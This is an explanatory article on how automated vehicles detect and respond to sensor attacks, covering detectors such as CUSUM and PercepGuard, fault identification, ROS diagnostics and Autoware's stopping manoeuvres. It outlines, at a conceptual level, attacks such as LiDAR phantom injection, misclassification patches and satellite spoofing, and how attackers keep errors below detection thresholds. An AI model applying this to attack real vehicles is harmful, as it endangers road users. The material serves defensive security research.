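# How automated vehicles act, or fail to act, on security alerts from their perception defences

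## Background on driving software, sensor attacks and alerts

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, such as a mapped city district or a motorway in daylight. It depends on measurements from its sensors, which usually include cameras, radar, a satellite positioning receiver and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses). Over the past decade, security researchers have found many ways to tamper with these measurements from outside the vehicle. They have also written software that checks sensor data, or the output of the perception software, for signs of an attack.

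Such software is a perception defence. It issues a message, called an alert, when its evidence of an attack crosses a threshold. An alert makes the car slow down, change lane or stop only if the software that plans the car's movements receives the alert, can interpret it and has a safe response ready. A response here means any change in sensing, planning or control that results from an alert, which excludes writing the alert to a log file.

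### The modular driving pipeline

Most automated vehicles divide the driving task among software modules that form a chain. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" that draws on 121 papers, describe the same basic chain in self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. In a car it looks like this:

| Module | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Raw measurements, such as camera images, LiDAR points and satellite position fixes |
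| Localisation | The vehicle's own position and heading, often on a detailed map |
| Perception | The objects around the vehicle, each with a class and a position, plus lanes and traffic lights |
| Tracking | A movement history for each object, joined up across successive frames |
| Prediction | Where each object is likely to be over the next few seconds |
| Planning | The path and speed that the vehicle should follow |
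| Control | Steering, throttle and braking commands |

A frame is one camera image or one LiDAR sweep, and the chain repeats as new frames arrive. Self-driving cars also rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. For example, a car may combine camera and LiDAR data into one list of objects, and combine satellite positioning, motion sensor and LiDAR data into one estimate of its position.

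*SoK*, an earlier survey of 53 papers by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), explains that industry favoured the modular design because engineers can debug and interpret it more easily and can write fixed safety rules into it. Some driving systems replace most of the chain with one learned model, but it is easier to see where an alert could enter the modular version.

Each module uses the output of earlier modules. The planner, which chooses the path and speed, receives detected objects, their predicted movements and the vehicle's position, but normally not the images or laser returns used to produce them. It therefore has little means of its own to tell a real car from a false one.

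### Who acts when automation fails

The right response to an alert depends partly on whether a person is driving. The engineering standards body SAE defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels are based on the expected roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle.

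Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A level 2 system controls steering and speed together, but the driver has to supervise it continuously. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation for such systems, leaves responsibility with the driver throughout. If the driver stops paying attention and ignores the system's warnings, the system has to stop the car. Only an automated driving system (ADS), at levels 3 to 5, may let the driver disengage from driving.

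At level 3 the driver can attend to other things but must take over when the system requests it. A level 4 system needs no driver within its stated operating conditions, and a level 5 system needs none anywhere. When a trip cannot safely continue, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several neighbouring definitions but not this one. The driving action that brings the vehicle to this state is a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains that reaching the minimal risk condition is the human driver's task at level 3 and the ADS's task at level 4.

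The essay also discusses whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count. In one example, a vehicle loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. The ADS may no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, even though the road and the rest of the car would permit a stop on the shoulder. The essay therefore distinguishes the condition a given system can reach from the condition people should expect of it. A car under a LiDAR attack is in much the same position, with the added difficulty that its sensor still delivers data.

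UN terminology is changing. Regulators adopted UN Regulation No 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A drafting proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

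### What a sensor attack changes

An attack affects the vehicle's driving through the error it leaves in the data. Most attacks produce a false object, a missing object, a wrong class or a shifted position.

A false object is a car or pedestrian in the perception output where the road is empty. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, false objects usually make the car brake needlessly. Missing a real object is more dangerous because the car may drive into it. In one of the team's own tests, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data made a widely used fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

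Perception software can detect an object but assign it the wrong class. A car that misreads a stop sign may drive past it. A wrong class can also cause errors in later stages of the driving software. Zhang and colleagues switched the label of one nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" in a dataset of real-world driving. The tracking software treated the two labels as separate objects, and after half a second it discarded the car's track and its movement history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the vehicle vanished from the predictions although perception still detected it.

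A position error can involve another road user or the vehicle itself. An error in the vehicle's own position affects more of the software, because perception, prediction and planning all use that position. In a third test, an error of less than a metre displaced every surrounding trajectory, and in one such case the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. All three tests used recorded data and errors that the researchers introduced themselves, so they show how modules react to an error but not how easily an attacker on a real road could cause it.

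### How an injected error reaches the brakes

Many errors never affect the vehicle's motion. Shen and colleagues note that a missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking, and that tracking can bridge a short gap in detection. Fusion stops other errors. For example, the camera may still detect an object that an attack has removed from the LiDAR data. It is hard to judge from the literature how often this happens, because researchers had evaluated only 4 of the 59 object-detection and localisation attacks in Zhang and colleagues' survey against systems that use sensor fusion.

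Zhang and colleagues devised the System Error Propagation Graph to trace which errors get through. It is a directed hypergraph, *G* = (*V*, *T*), with a set of nodes *V* and a set of transitions *T* between them. In a hypergraph, one transition can join several starting nodes to several end nodes, which suits a fusion step that takes input from more than one sensor. A node represents a physical attack, an error inside a module, or a physical consequence such as hard braking or a collision. Its attributes include continuity (whether the error lasts for one frame, several or all of them) and the distance between the error's location and the victim vehicle. Each transition has a condition on these attributes, and the error propagates only if that condition holds.

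In the worked example, an attacker adds false points to the LiDAR data so that a phantom lead vehicle appears, and the victim vehicle brakes for it. The graph contains a short route and a long route from this attack to hard braking. On the short route, perception reports a car directly in front and the planner brakes at once. This requires the phantom to be close, and attackers find it difficult to create a convincing object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR.

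The long route works with a phantom at medium range:

1. The false points produce a false detection, which has to dominate sensor fusion to survive it.
2. The detection recurs over many frames and appears to move. Tracking joins the separate detections into one persistent object, which raises the error's continuity from medium to high.
3. Prediction extends the phantom's movement into the future and forecasts a conflict close to the vehicle. The distance attribute changes from medium to close.
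4. The planner receives a conflict at close range and chooses hard braking, which control carries out.

No module malfunctions after the first step. By working as designed, tracking and prediction turn a distant, intermittent error into an urgent one.

The graph is qualitative, so a path through it shows a plausible route to braking and the conditions for it, but not its probability. Two experts independently drew the graph for each attack, following common rules, and settled their differences by discussion. In a pilot study, 15 security researchers each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% of them rated it correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53% approved of the way it models uncertainty.

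### The data path and the alert path

The phantom vehicle is an entry in the list of objects, in the same format as every real car, and the planner and other later modules already read that list. But when a perception defence detects the false LiDAR points in the second frame and issues an alert, the planner can act on it only if engineers have defined a message for the alert, connected it to the planner and written a rule for how the planner should respond. Otherwise, the phantom stays in the list and the car brakes as it would have without the defence.

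Some defences avoid this problem because they act on the data itself. Fusion or a more robust perception model can reduce an error before the data reaches later modules. A detector produces a warning, which someone must then connect to the rest of the driving software. Of the nine defences that Shen and colleagues reviewed in 2022, six only detected attacks and three made the perception software harder to fool.

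Nine is a small sample, but later work describes a similar gap. According to *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most research on intrusion response "isolates detection from control", offers a limited set of fixed reactions, or lacks a way to involve people. The paper proposes its own way to connect detection and control, so it has some reason to stress the gap. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also argues that secure perception needs a mitigation strategy as well as a detector. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for driving systems that use one learned model, but leaves the switch to a backup controller for future work.

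*REVIVE* (2026) shows where the missing connection would go. REVIVE restores camera images after someone has covered or dirtied the lens. It runs between the camera and the object detector, ahead of fusion, planning and control. When confidence in a restored image is low, the vehicle should fall back on its other sensors, degraded driving or a safe stop. The evaluation covers only whether the restored image is good enough for object detection, not whether the car could then complete a manoeuvre safely. The design therefore assumes that the rest of the vehicle has a fallback and can act on the low confidence.

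### Four outcomes of an alert

When a perception defence issues an alert, the vehicle can record it, report it to someone outside the vehicle, show it to a person or change how it drives in response. It can do more than one of these for the same alert.

Recording means that the software writes the alert to a log, perhaps with the sensor data from that moment, and keeps driving as before. Investigators can read the log after a crash, and engineers can use it to improve the detector.

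A vehicle can also report the alert to a security operations centre, the team and systems that collect and analyse security events from a fleet. Analysts there can notice patterns across vehicles. Alerts from ten vehicles at the same junction, for example, would suggest a roadside attacker more than a broken sensor. Braking for a phantom takes seconds, so a report will usually come too late to help the car that sent it. The European Commission defines "in-service monitoring" and "in-service reporting" for fully automated vehicles, but these definitions concern safety performance in general and do not mention security alerts.

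The value of showing the alert to a person depends heavily on the level of automation. A level 2 driver is already supposed to be watching the road and can see that there is no car ahead. A level 3 driver may be reading and needs time to understand the situation. In a level 4 vehicle there may be nobody on board who can act. The Commission's rules provide for an on-board operator or a remote intervention operator, who may ask the ADS to start an MRM but may not drive the vehicle. The ADS still carries out the manoeuvre, using whatever sensors it has left.

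Only a change in driving, or in the sensing behind it, counts as a response. It can be as mild as a lower maximum speed or as strong as an MRM. Both appear in the Commission's definition of a "control strategy", along with collision avoidance and remote intervention. The definition gives bad weather and failures as examples of conditions that call for such a strategy. It doesn't mention sensor attacks, although the list is open-ended. For the phantom lead vehicle, a response might be to brake gently while checking the LiDAR against the camera and radar. Engineers have to choose that response in advance, knowing that some alerts will be false and the car ahead real.

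## What an alert says and what a planner needs to know

A rule for responding to an alert can use only the information in the alert. Many detectors supply a single bit, attack or no attack, because of how they turn sensor data into a decision.

### From evidence to an alert

Most perception defences start with a consistency check, which compares two pieces of information that should agree if nobody has interfered. The two pieces may come from different sensors, such as the obstacles that the camera and the LiDAR each detect, or from a single sensor. For example, the detector in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs two models on camera images, one that draws boxes around objects and one that marks their outlines. A mismatch between their outputs is evidence of an attack.

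When the compared quantities are numbers, the difference between them is called a residual. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) defines it as the actual measurement minus the estimate. Ideally, the residual is zero before an attack and nonzero afterwards. Real sensors are noisy, so a detector needs a threshold to separate ordinary error from suspicious error.

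The simplest test compares each residual with the threshold separately. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) calls this a stateless test. An attacker can evade it by keeping every single error just below the threshold. A stateful test also takes earlier residuals into account. A popular one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced:

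*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + |*r*ᵢ| − *b*), with *S*₀ = 0

Here *r*ᵢ is the residual at step *i*, and the detector issues an alert when *S*ᵢ exceeds a threshold. Subtracting *b* at each step stops the sum from growing steadily under normal noise. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alert.

Suppose a car compares two estimates of its sideways position in the lane, one from its localisation software and one that its camera measures from the lane markings. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applies CUSUM to the difference between the two in a defence called LD3. The example below uses invented numbers, with *b* = 0.2 metres and an alert threshold of 0.5 metres.

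| Step | Residual (m) | Size of residual minus *b* | Sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.7 (alert) |

The isolated jump at step 2 has no lasting effect, but three moderate errors in a row raise an alert. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.6 metres would have missed them. Larger errors are detected sooner. Starting from zero, a steady residual of 0.8 metres triggers an alert at once, and one of 0.3 metres takes six steps. An error that never exceeds 0.2 metres triggers no alert, so *b* also sets the largest error an attacker can sustain unnoticed.

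By step 6 the detector has discarded much of what a planner could use. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the error, so the planner cannot tell whether the car is too far left or too far right. (*Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration* uses a two-sided CUSUM, which keeps separate sums for positive and negative residuals.) The sum was last at zero at step 3, which suggests that the problem began at step 4, but a bare alert gives only the time of step 6. The sum also does not show whether the localisation software or the lane camera is wrong.

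The end of an attack is just as hard to recognise. The detector usually resets the sum to zero after an alert. If the residual stays at 0.5 metres, the sum needs two steps to pass the threshold again, so the detector alerts only every second step even though the attack continues. A planner that treated each gap as the end of the attack would keep switching its response on and off.

### PercepGuard

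A detector can also compare labels instead of numbers. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which is designed to catch attacks that change an object's class. In the main example, an attacker mounts a screen on the back of a vehicle and displays a pattern that makes the car behind classify the vehicle as a person, which may cause that car to brake hard on a motorway.

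PercepGuard relies on differences in how people and vehicles appear and move in a camera image. The box around a person is usually tall and narrow, and it tends to drift towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches. The box around a vehicle ahead is wider and stays near the centre. The check works as follows:

1. An object detector gives the object a class and a box in every frame, and a tracker joins the boxes into a track.
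2. PercepGuard reduces each box to four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width.
3. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, takes in each new box and predicts the object's class from the track alone.
4. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard compares this prediction with the object detector's class and raises an alert if they differ.

PercepGuard's network does not use the image, so the method does not depend on how the attacker altered it. But the method needs an object's track, so it cannot check an object that an attack hides completely.

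About five frames are enough for PercepGuard to reach a decision, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But their test videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. Their tests don't show whether the network would do as well with 0.17 seconds of movement. In a later comparison in simulation, Xu, Deng and Zhang measured a delay of 435 milliseconds between the start of a misclassification attack and PercepGuard's alert (*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, 2025).

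Man and colleagues used two datasets. They took about 5,000 objects in five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks) from BDD100K, which contains real dashcam footage. They recorded the other dataset, 1,000 videos with three classes, in the CARLA driving simulator. It includes the car's own speed and each object's relative speed. The network can use these speeds as extra evidence, since an object labelled as a person that keeps pace with a car at 40 miles per hour is probably a vehicle.

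PercepGuard's false positive and true positive rates are both measured per object track. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tracks that PercepGuard flags. The true positive rate is the share of successfully misclassified objects that it catches, so attacks that failed to fool the object detector do not count.

| Dataset and evidence | Attacker | False positive rate | True positive rate |
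|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | Unaware of PercepGuard | 5% | 99.6–100% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Aware of it, using a patch on the vehicle | 5% | 86–99%, lower for larger patches |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Aware of it, altering over half the image | 5% | 42% |
| CARLA, boxes and speeds | Aware of it, attacking the camera | 8% | 99% |
| CARLA, boxes and speeds | Aware of it, attacking the camera and speed sensor | 8% | 85% |
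| CARLA, boxes and speeds | Aware of it, attacking the camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 8% | 73% |

The PercepGuard paper's summary gives a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 99% against attackers who know about the defence. For the largest patches, these figures come from different datasets. In CARLA, PercepGuard caught 99% of such attacks and flagged 8% of harmless tracks. On BDD100K, it caught 86% of the attacks and flagged 5% of harmless tracks. With dozens of tracks in view on a busy street, either false positive rate could mean frequent alerts.

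The team also drove behind a truck with a 40-inch screen on its back, and used a projector in other runs. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at about 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. People drove both vehicles and the team analysed the recordings afterwards, so no planner received an alert. PercepGuard does much worse against some newer attacks outside driving. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports an average detection rate of 2.8% for one attack on cameras that follow a single target.

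Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planner rather than instruct it to ignore the object, because some alerts will be false. Ignoring the object would also be unsafe in the case of the screen on the truck, because the car would drive into the truck even though there is no person on the road.

### Attack, fault or unfamiliar scene

PercepGuard is a runtime monitor, software that checks another component while that component runs. Most runtime monitors look for errors whether or not an attacker caused them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides these monitors by what they check.

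An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is within its stated operating conditions. It usually applies fixed rules and often needs extra sensors. A fog alert can provide an innocent explanation for another monitor's alert, but it is not evidence of an attack.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input differs from the model's training data. A simple version measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The monitor cannot distinguish an attack from a fault or an unusual scene, because a laser pointed at the camera, a dirty lens and low sun can all produce unfamiliar images.

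An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for abnormal model behaviour, meaning signs of error in the model's internal values or its output. Dario and colleagues place adversarial attacks in this category because the altered input can look normal to the other monitors. Their definition also covers checks on whether a model's predictions are coherent, as in PercepGuard. An OMS alert can therefore suggest an attack, but it can also come from an ordinary mistake, because a model can fail on a normal image that nobody has altered.

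Residuals are ambiguous in the same way. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) treats attacks as "induced faults" and applies standard fault-detection tests to them. A large residual could come from a spoofed satellite receiver or a broken one. The difference matters to a planner because an attacker, unlike a broken receiver, can adapt to the car's response.

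Combining monitors narrows the cause somewhat. An abnormal model output in good weather, on a familiar-looking image, is more suspicious than the same output in fog. But each monitor adds false alerts. Dario and colleagues tested all three on software that finds runways in simulated images of aircraft landings. The software made errors on 20% of 2,212 images, and the monitors together caught about half of these errors. They also rejected 31% of all the images even though the software had handled them correctly. A second test added blur, fog, noise and brightness changes. Neither test included attacks, so they didn't measure how well the combined monitors distinguish an attack from other causes.

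### One alert, two opposite actions

Even when an attack is certain, the planner may not have enough information to choose a response. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its LiDAR detects a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead, while its camera shows an empty road. A consistency check finds the mismatch and issues the alert "attack detected".

If an attacker has added false points to the LiDAR data, the road is clear and the car should keep going, since hard braking could cause a rear-end collision. If an attacker has hidden a real vehicle from the camera, the car should brake. Braking firmly at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres to stop, which leaves 17 metres, or roughly 0.8 seconds, to decide. A detector as slow as PercepGuard in Xu and colleagues' comparison would take half of that time.

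The alert is correct in both cases, but it supports opposite actions because it does not identify the faulty sensor. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) distinguish fault detection, or establishing that something is wrong, from fault identification, or establishing what is wrong. They point out that a failed comparison between camera and LiDAR shows only that one of them is wrong or that the test raised a false alarm. The comparison may also pass when both sensors miss the same obstacle.

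Their probabilistic model, Noisy-OR, assigns each possible fault a probability *p*_d of making the test fail when the fault is present, and a probability *p*_a of doing so when it is absent. If *p*_d = 0.9 and *p*_a = 0.05 for both sensors, the test fails with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.95) = 0.905 when only the LiDAR is wrong, and with the same probability when only the camera is wrong. A failed test therefore gives the planner no reason to suspect one sensor more than the other.

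More tests can show which sensor is probably at fault. Suppose the car also has radar, which detects the stationary vehicle. The camera now disagrees with both LiDAR and radar, which agree with each other. One of Antonante and colleagues' algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results, which here is a single camera fault. The vehicle is probably real, so the car should brake.

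This reasoning suits accidental faults better than attacks. An attacker who deceives the LiDAR and the radar together produces the same pattern of results, but the smallest explanation is wrong. In simulated driving with Baidu's Apollo software, the monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds and gave enough notice for the vehicle to stop before a collision in realistic scenarios. The paper leaves the choice of response to future work.

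### The content of a useful alert

The stationary vehicle shows why a planner needs to know which sensor is suspect and what kind of error it is making. Four other fields would help the planner choose a response and end it: the detector's confidence, the error's start time, the alert's expiry time, and a list of the outputs that remain trustworthy.

Among driving-security detectors, the one by Xu and colleagues comes closest to identifying the kind of error. The software predicts where corners and other distinctive points should appear in the next camera image, given the vehicle's estimated motion, and measures the average gap between the predicted and observed points. A large gap across the image indicates a false motion estimate. A small gap combined with a sudden jump in position indicates a false satellite position. If the points inside an object's box still match but the object has vanished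 from the detections, the software reports a hidden object. If the points match but the object's class has changed, it reports a misclassification.

In simulation, this method caught 99.5% of attacks in under 100 milliseconds, except in fog, where it caught none. It also raised false alarms at motorway speeds. The researchers simulated the attacks by altering messages inside the driving software, and ran their physical tests on a small ground robot.

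The table compares the fields with what three of the methods produce.

| Field | Man and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Antonante and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect sensor or object | The object | The motion estimate, position or object | The faulty modules and outputs |
| Kind of error | Wrong class only | One of four attacks | Any failure on a list drawn up in advance |
| Confidence | Not by default, though the network computes class scores | No, fixed thresholds | Most likely faults, in the probabilistic version |
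| Start time | No | No | Possible, if the tests span several moments |
| Expiry | No | No | No |
| Outputs still trustworthy | No | No | Implied: those with no fault |

The planner needs to know when an attack began because a false measurement may already have affected other estimates. If satellite spoofing began three seconds before the alert, the planner should also distrust the position the car calculated during those three seconds, because disconnecting the receiver does not remove the earlier error.

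How long an alert should last depends on the attack. An alert about a screen on a truck can lapse when the truck turns off the road, but a position alert should last until the car has confirmed its position by other means. Without an expiry or an explicit all-clear, the planner has to infer whether the alert still applies, and the CUSUM example shows that a pause in the alerts is not reliable evidence that the attack has ended.

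The outputs that remain trustworthy determine how much normal driving can continue. When an attack changes only a truck's class, the planner can still use the truck's position and speed to keep its distance, treating the truck as an object of unknown type. When an attack falsifies the car's own position, distances to nearby obstacles may still be correct, but the car can no longer rely on its map to tell which lane those obstacles are in. A PercepGuard alert doesn't guarantee that even the truck's position is correct, because attackers who know about PercepGuard also try to alter the bounding boxes.

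### Scoring an error by its effect on the planned path

Many perception errors never affect the vehicle's motion, so another way to make an alert useful is to calculate how much the error matters. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) propose a score that depends on the vehicle's planned path.

The method starts with the scene as the car perceives it and constructs plausible alternatives that correct the suspected error. For instance, if radar detects an obstacle that the camera missed, the alternatives include that obstacle. A prediction model then generates many possible futures for each scene, assuming the car follows its current plan. The method scores each future, giving higher scores to more dangerous situations, such as a fast approach to another vehicle.

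Let *A* be the cost in the perceived scene and *B* the cost in the alternatives. The relative scenario risk is

*R* = Pr(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

*R* is the probability that the corrected scene is dangerous given that the perceived scene looks acceptable. The cost limit *θ* adapts to the situation. With the setting that worked best, *θ* is the cost that 99% of futures in the perceived scene stay below, so heavy traffic alone does not trigger an alert. The costs of the two scenes depend on each other in an unknown way, so the method calculates a lower bound on *R* that holds with a chosen confidence and triggers an alert when this bound exceeds 0.9.

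Antonante and colleagues used the NuPlan dataset and simulator to design 100 driving scenarios with perception errors, 24 of which ended in a collision. The method flagged 22 of these 24 and 5 of the 76 harmless scenarios. The first alert came an average of 4.72 seconds before the collision, and the median was about three seconds. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users may steer towards a collision, flagged 23 of the 24 but also nearly all the harmless scenarios. The false positive rate of about 7% is per scenario of up to 20 seconds, so it is not comparable with PercepGuard's rate, which is per track.

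The test favoured the method because the researchers built the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene. A real car would have to build them from its remaining sensors, after another monitor had identified the error. The researchers also injected faults rather than attacks. If the only input were "attack detected", there would be no way to tell whether the method should add a vehicle to the scene or remove one. Calculation time also limits the method. Each estimate took 0.29 seconds on average on a desktop computer, though the team expects a faster prediction model to reduce this.

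*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method in which the vehicle acts on the riskiest of the true states that could have produced the perception output, given known limits on perception error. It therefore doesn't need a single corrected scene. In a lane-keeping example, risk is the distance from the lane centre, so the car steers as if it were as far off-centre as the reading allows. The paper proves that the vehicle stays within its safe states as long as the perception error stays within those limits, but an attacker may cause larger errors. If the limits are wide enough to include phantom vehicles, the riskiest interpretation of the LiDAR and camera mismatch is that the vehicle ahead is real. The car would then brake for every phantom, which is often what the attacker wants.

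## Where alerts go in vehicle software

An alert can affect driving only if it reaches a program that controls the vehicle. Robots and cars already have software channels for messages about faults and intrusions, and engineers who add a perception defence would normally connect it to one of these. ROS, a software framework for robots, has a diagnostic system that records such messages and displays them to a person. Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, can stop the car in response to them. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, specifies a system that stores security events and can report them to analysts outside the vehicle.

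In the earlier example, where only the LiDAR detects a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has about 0.8 seconds to decide whether to brake. An alert that takes longer arrives too late for the planner to use in that decision, though it may still help an investigator.

### ROS diagnostics

In ROS, programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics, and any node can subscribe to a topic to read its messages. The standard for diagnostic messages is Open Robotics' *Diagnostic System for Robots Running ROS* (REP 107, 2010).

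A diagnostic message lists the status of one or more components. Each status contains the component's name, a level (OK, warning or error), a short text, a hardware identifier and a list of extra values. A defence that compares the camera with the LiDAR could report an error with the text "camera and LiDAR disagree". The status then takes this route:

1. The component publishes the status on the diagnostics topic, by default once per second.
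2. An aggregator node collects the latest status from each component and groups related ones.
3. A monitoring program shows the result to the robot's operator, and a recorder saves the messages for later analysis.

Alerts sent by this route do not go to the planner. The planner could subscribe to the topic, but REP 107 uses loosely structured data because it is meant for people to read. The planner would have to interpret wording and extra values that each component's developer chose freely.

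The default rate is also too slow for the car in the example. A status may appear up to a second after the detection, and in a full second the car travels 20 metres and passes the point where it had to brake. Engineers can raise the rate, but the standard also allows for unreliable transmission and out-of-date data.

REP 107 rules out a safety role for these messages. The diagnostic system "is not going to halt the system in any way", so designers have to deal with unsafe conditions separately. In the standard's example, the PR2 robot halts all its motors when one fails and also sends an error message, but the message does not cause the halt. A perception defence would likewise need separate connections to the vehicle's controls and to the diagnostics.

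A perception defence is also outside the standard's intended scope, which is hardware only. If every software component sent diagnostics, the operator would face too much noise and the logs would be much harder to analyse.

### What a status message leaves out

In a 2026 Open Robotics forum discussion titled *Why we did not extend /diagnostics?*, the developers of ros2_medkit, a fault-management tool for ROS 2, argue that a fault has a history that a status describing one moment cannot capture. The /diagnostics aggregator keeps only the latest status from each component. The system does not track when a fault began, how often it has returned, whether it is still active or whether anyone has acknowledged it. The standard viewer keeps only the last 30 messages, so a brief fault at night no longer appears there by morning.

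A planner needs some of the same information. A perception defence could write an attack's start time and expiry into the extra values, but no standard component would read them.

The developers' solution is a separate record that stores each fault's code, severity, times of first and latest occurrence, count and status. Reports of failure move a counter towards "confirmed", and reports of success can move it towards "healed". By default, one failure report confirms a fault. The tool can then save a recording from five seconds before the confirmation to one second after. Laptops, fleet servers and other tools can query the record, but the discussion does not describe a connection to the robot's motion control.

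A developer of sensor fusion software replied that the software had failed badly three times that year while every status remained at OK. In a further case, a check on satellite positions scaled its threshold with the software's estimate of its uncertainty, which made the threshold far too loose. Over 222 position fixes, the largest deviation score was 0.42, against a threshold of 16.27. The developer then added false positions to a recorded drive. The check accepted a 15-metre jump, which moved the estimated position by 4.5 metres, and rejected nothing until the jump reached 30 metres.

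These were accidental faults on a small outdoor robot, but satellite spoofing would exploit the same weakness. The check was running and reported every position as accepted, although it was almost incapable of raising an alert.

The developer's second check compared each position with the previous few. For a 60-metre jump, it reduced the error from 15.73 to 1.34 metres. But for a 2-metre jump, it increased the error from 0.17 to 1.53 metres, because it accepted the false position and rejected the next genuine one. It reported one rejection, as the developer expected from a recording with one false position, so the number of alerts couldn't show that the check had rejected the wrong measurement.

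The participants' proposals include a third result, "not evaluated", for periods when a check has no valid basis for a pass or a fail. Perception defences need this result too, for example before PercepGuard has a long enough track. If the defence reports OK then, a program that reads the status may rely on the sensors more than the evidence supports.

### Autoware's diagnostic graph

Autoware connects diagnostics to the vehicle's motion. According to Autoware's *Diagnostics* documentation, the software arranges its functions in a dependency graph and gives each an error level on the same scale as ROS diagnostics. Sensors and other hardware are at the bottom of the graph, modules such as perception and localisation in the middle, and driving modes at the top. Whoever configures the system decides which functions to include and how they depend on each other.

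In the documentation's example, perception depends on the camera and the LiDAR, while localisation depends on the LiDAR and a motion sensor. Autonomous mode needs perception, localisation and the vehicle interface, but emergency mode needs only the vehicle interface. A camera error therefore puts perception and autonomous mode into error, while localisation and emergency mode stay at OK.

An alert that enters this graph takes the following route to the brakes:

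1. A diagnostic status reports an error, which spreads upwards to every function that depends on it.
2. Autoware publishes a message that lists the operating modes and stopping manoeuvres that are still available.
3. The MRM handler, a node that selects a minimal risk manoeuvre, reads this message. If autonomous mode is no longer available, it orders a stop.
4. The component responsible for that manoeuvre produces the driving commands. It may be a special mode of the normal planner or an independent module.
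5. A command selector passes these commands to the vehicle in place of the normal ones.

Autoware's *mrm_handler* documentation gives the handler's default settings. The handler runs ten times per second, so it adds at most about a tenth of a second to the delay. If the availability message fails to arrive for half a second, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. ROS diagnostics have no such rule, and a missing message there is at most marked "stale" on the operator's screen. The half-second rule covers only the availability message. If the perception defence itself crashes, the engineers who integrated it have to decide whether its missing messages count as an error.

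The handler's input shows which modes are available but not why. If the defence reports both a hidden real vehicle and a phantom as perception errors, the handler receives the same message for each. The car stops in both cases, so the software doesn't have to decide which sensor to trust, but it discards information that could have supported a better response. An attacker who wants the car to stop would succeed because of the alert, even if the planner had ignored the phantom.

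### Autoware's stopping manoeuvres

Autoware's *Fail-safe* documentation describes three manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | What the vehicle does | In the standard launch configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Brakes as hard as possible | On |
| Comfortable stop | Stops quickly, at a comfortable deceleration | On |
| Pull over | Moves to the side of the road and stops | Off |

The comfortable stop is also off by default in the handler's own package. A team that starts the handler with those defaults, without the standard launch configuration, would have only the emergency stop.

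By default, Autoware can change from a comfortable stop or a pull-over to an emergency stop, but not the reverse. It reports whether the manoeuvre is under way, has succeeded or has failed, so other applications can follow its progress. It does not yet prompt a person to take over, because the interface for doing so has not been released.

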